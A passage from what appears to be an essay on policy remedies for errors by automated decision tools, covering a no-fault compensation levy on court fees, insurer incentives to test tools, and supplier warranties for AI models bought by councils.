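If one decision in a thousand wrongly costs somebody £20,000, a charge of £20 per case would pay for full compensation. A court could add that to its filing fee and compensate people without proof of fault, much as New Zealand does for accidental injuries. This would treat the loser in the missing-diary case better than any of the legal claims above. But the court would need a reliable error rate, which few institutions have, and it could compensate people only if somebody found the error. Insurers might encourage institutions to measure their error rates more reliably by charging less to those that test their tools.

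Supplier warranties are the cheapest remedy when a model has changed. A city could require the supplier to keep one version in place from the first bid to the award, give 30 days' notice of any change, and report known faults, with liability capped according to the value of the contracts the city awards instead of the price of the software. A supplier can reasonably promise these things because it controls them, but it can't sensibly promise that the model will never overlook an annex. A buyer who insists on that promise will either pay heavily for it or find it limited by other clauses. Small councils could get better terms by buying jointly, since a supplier might accept terms from fifty towns that it would refuse from one.
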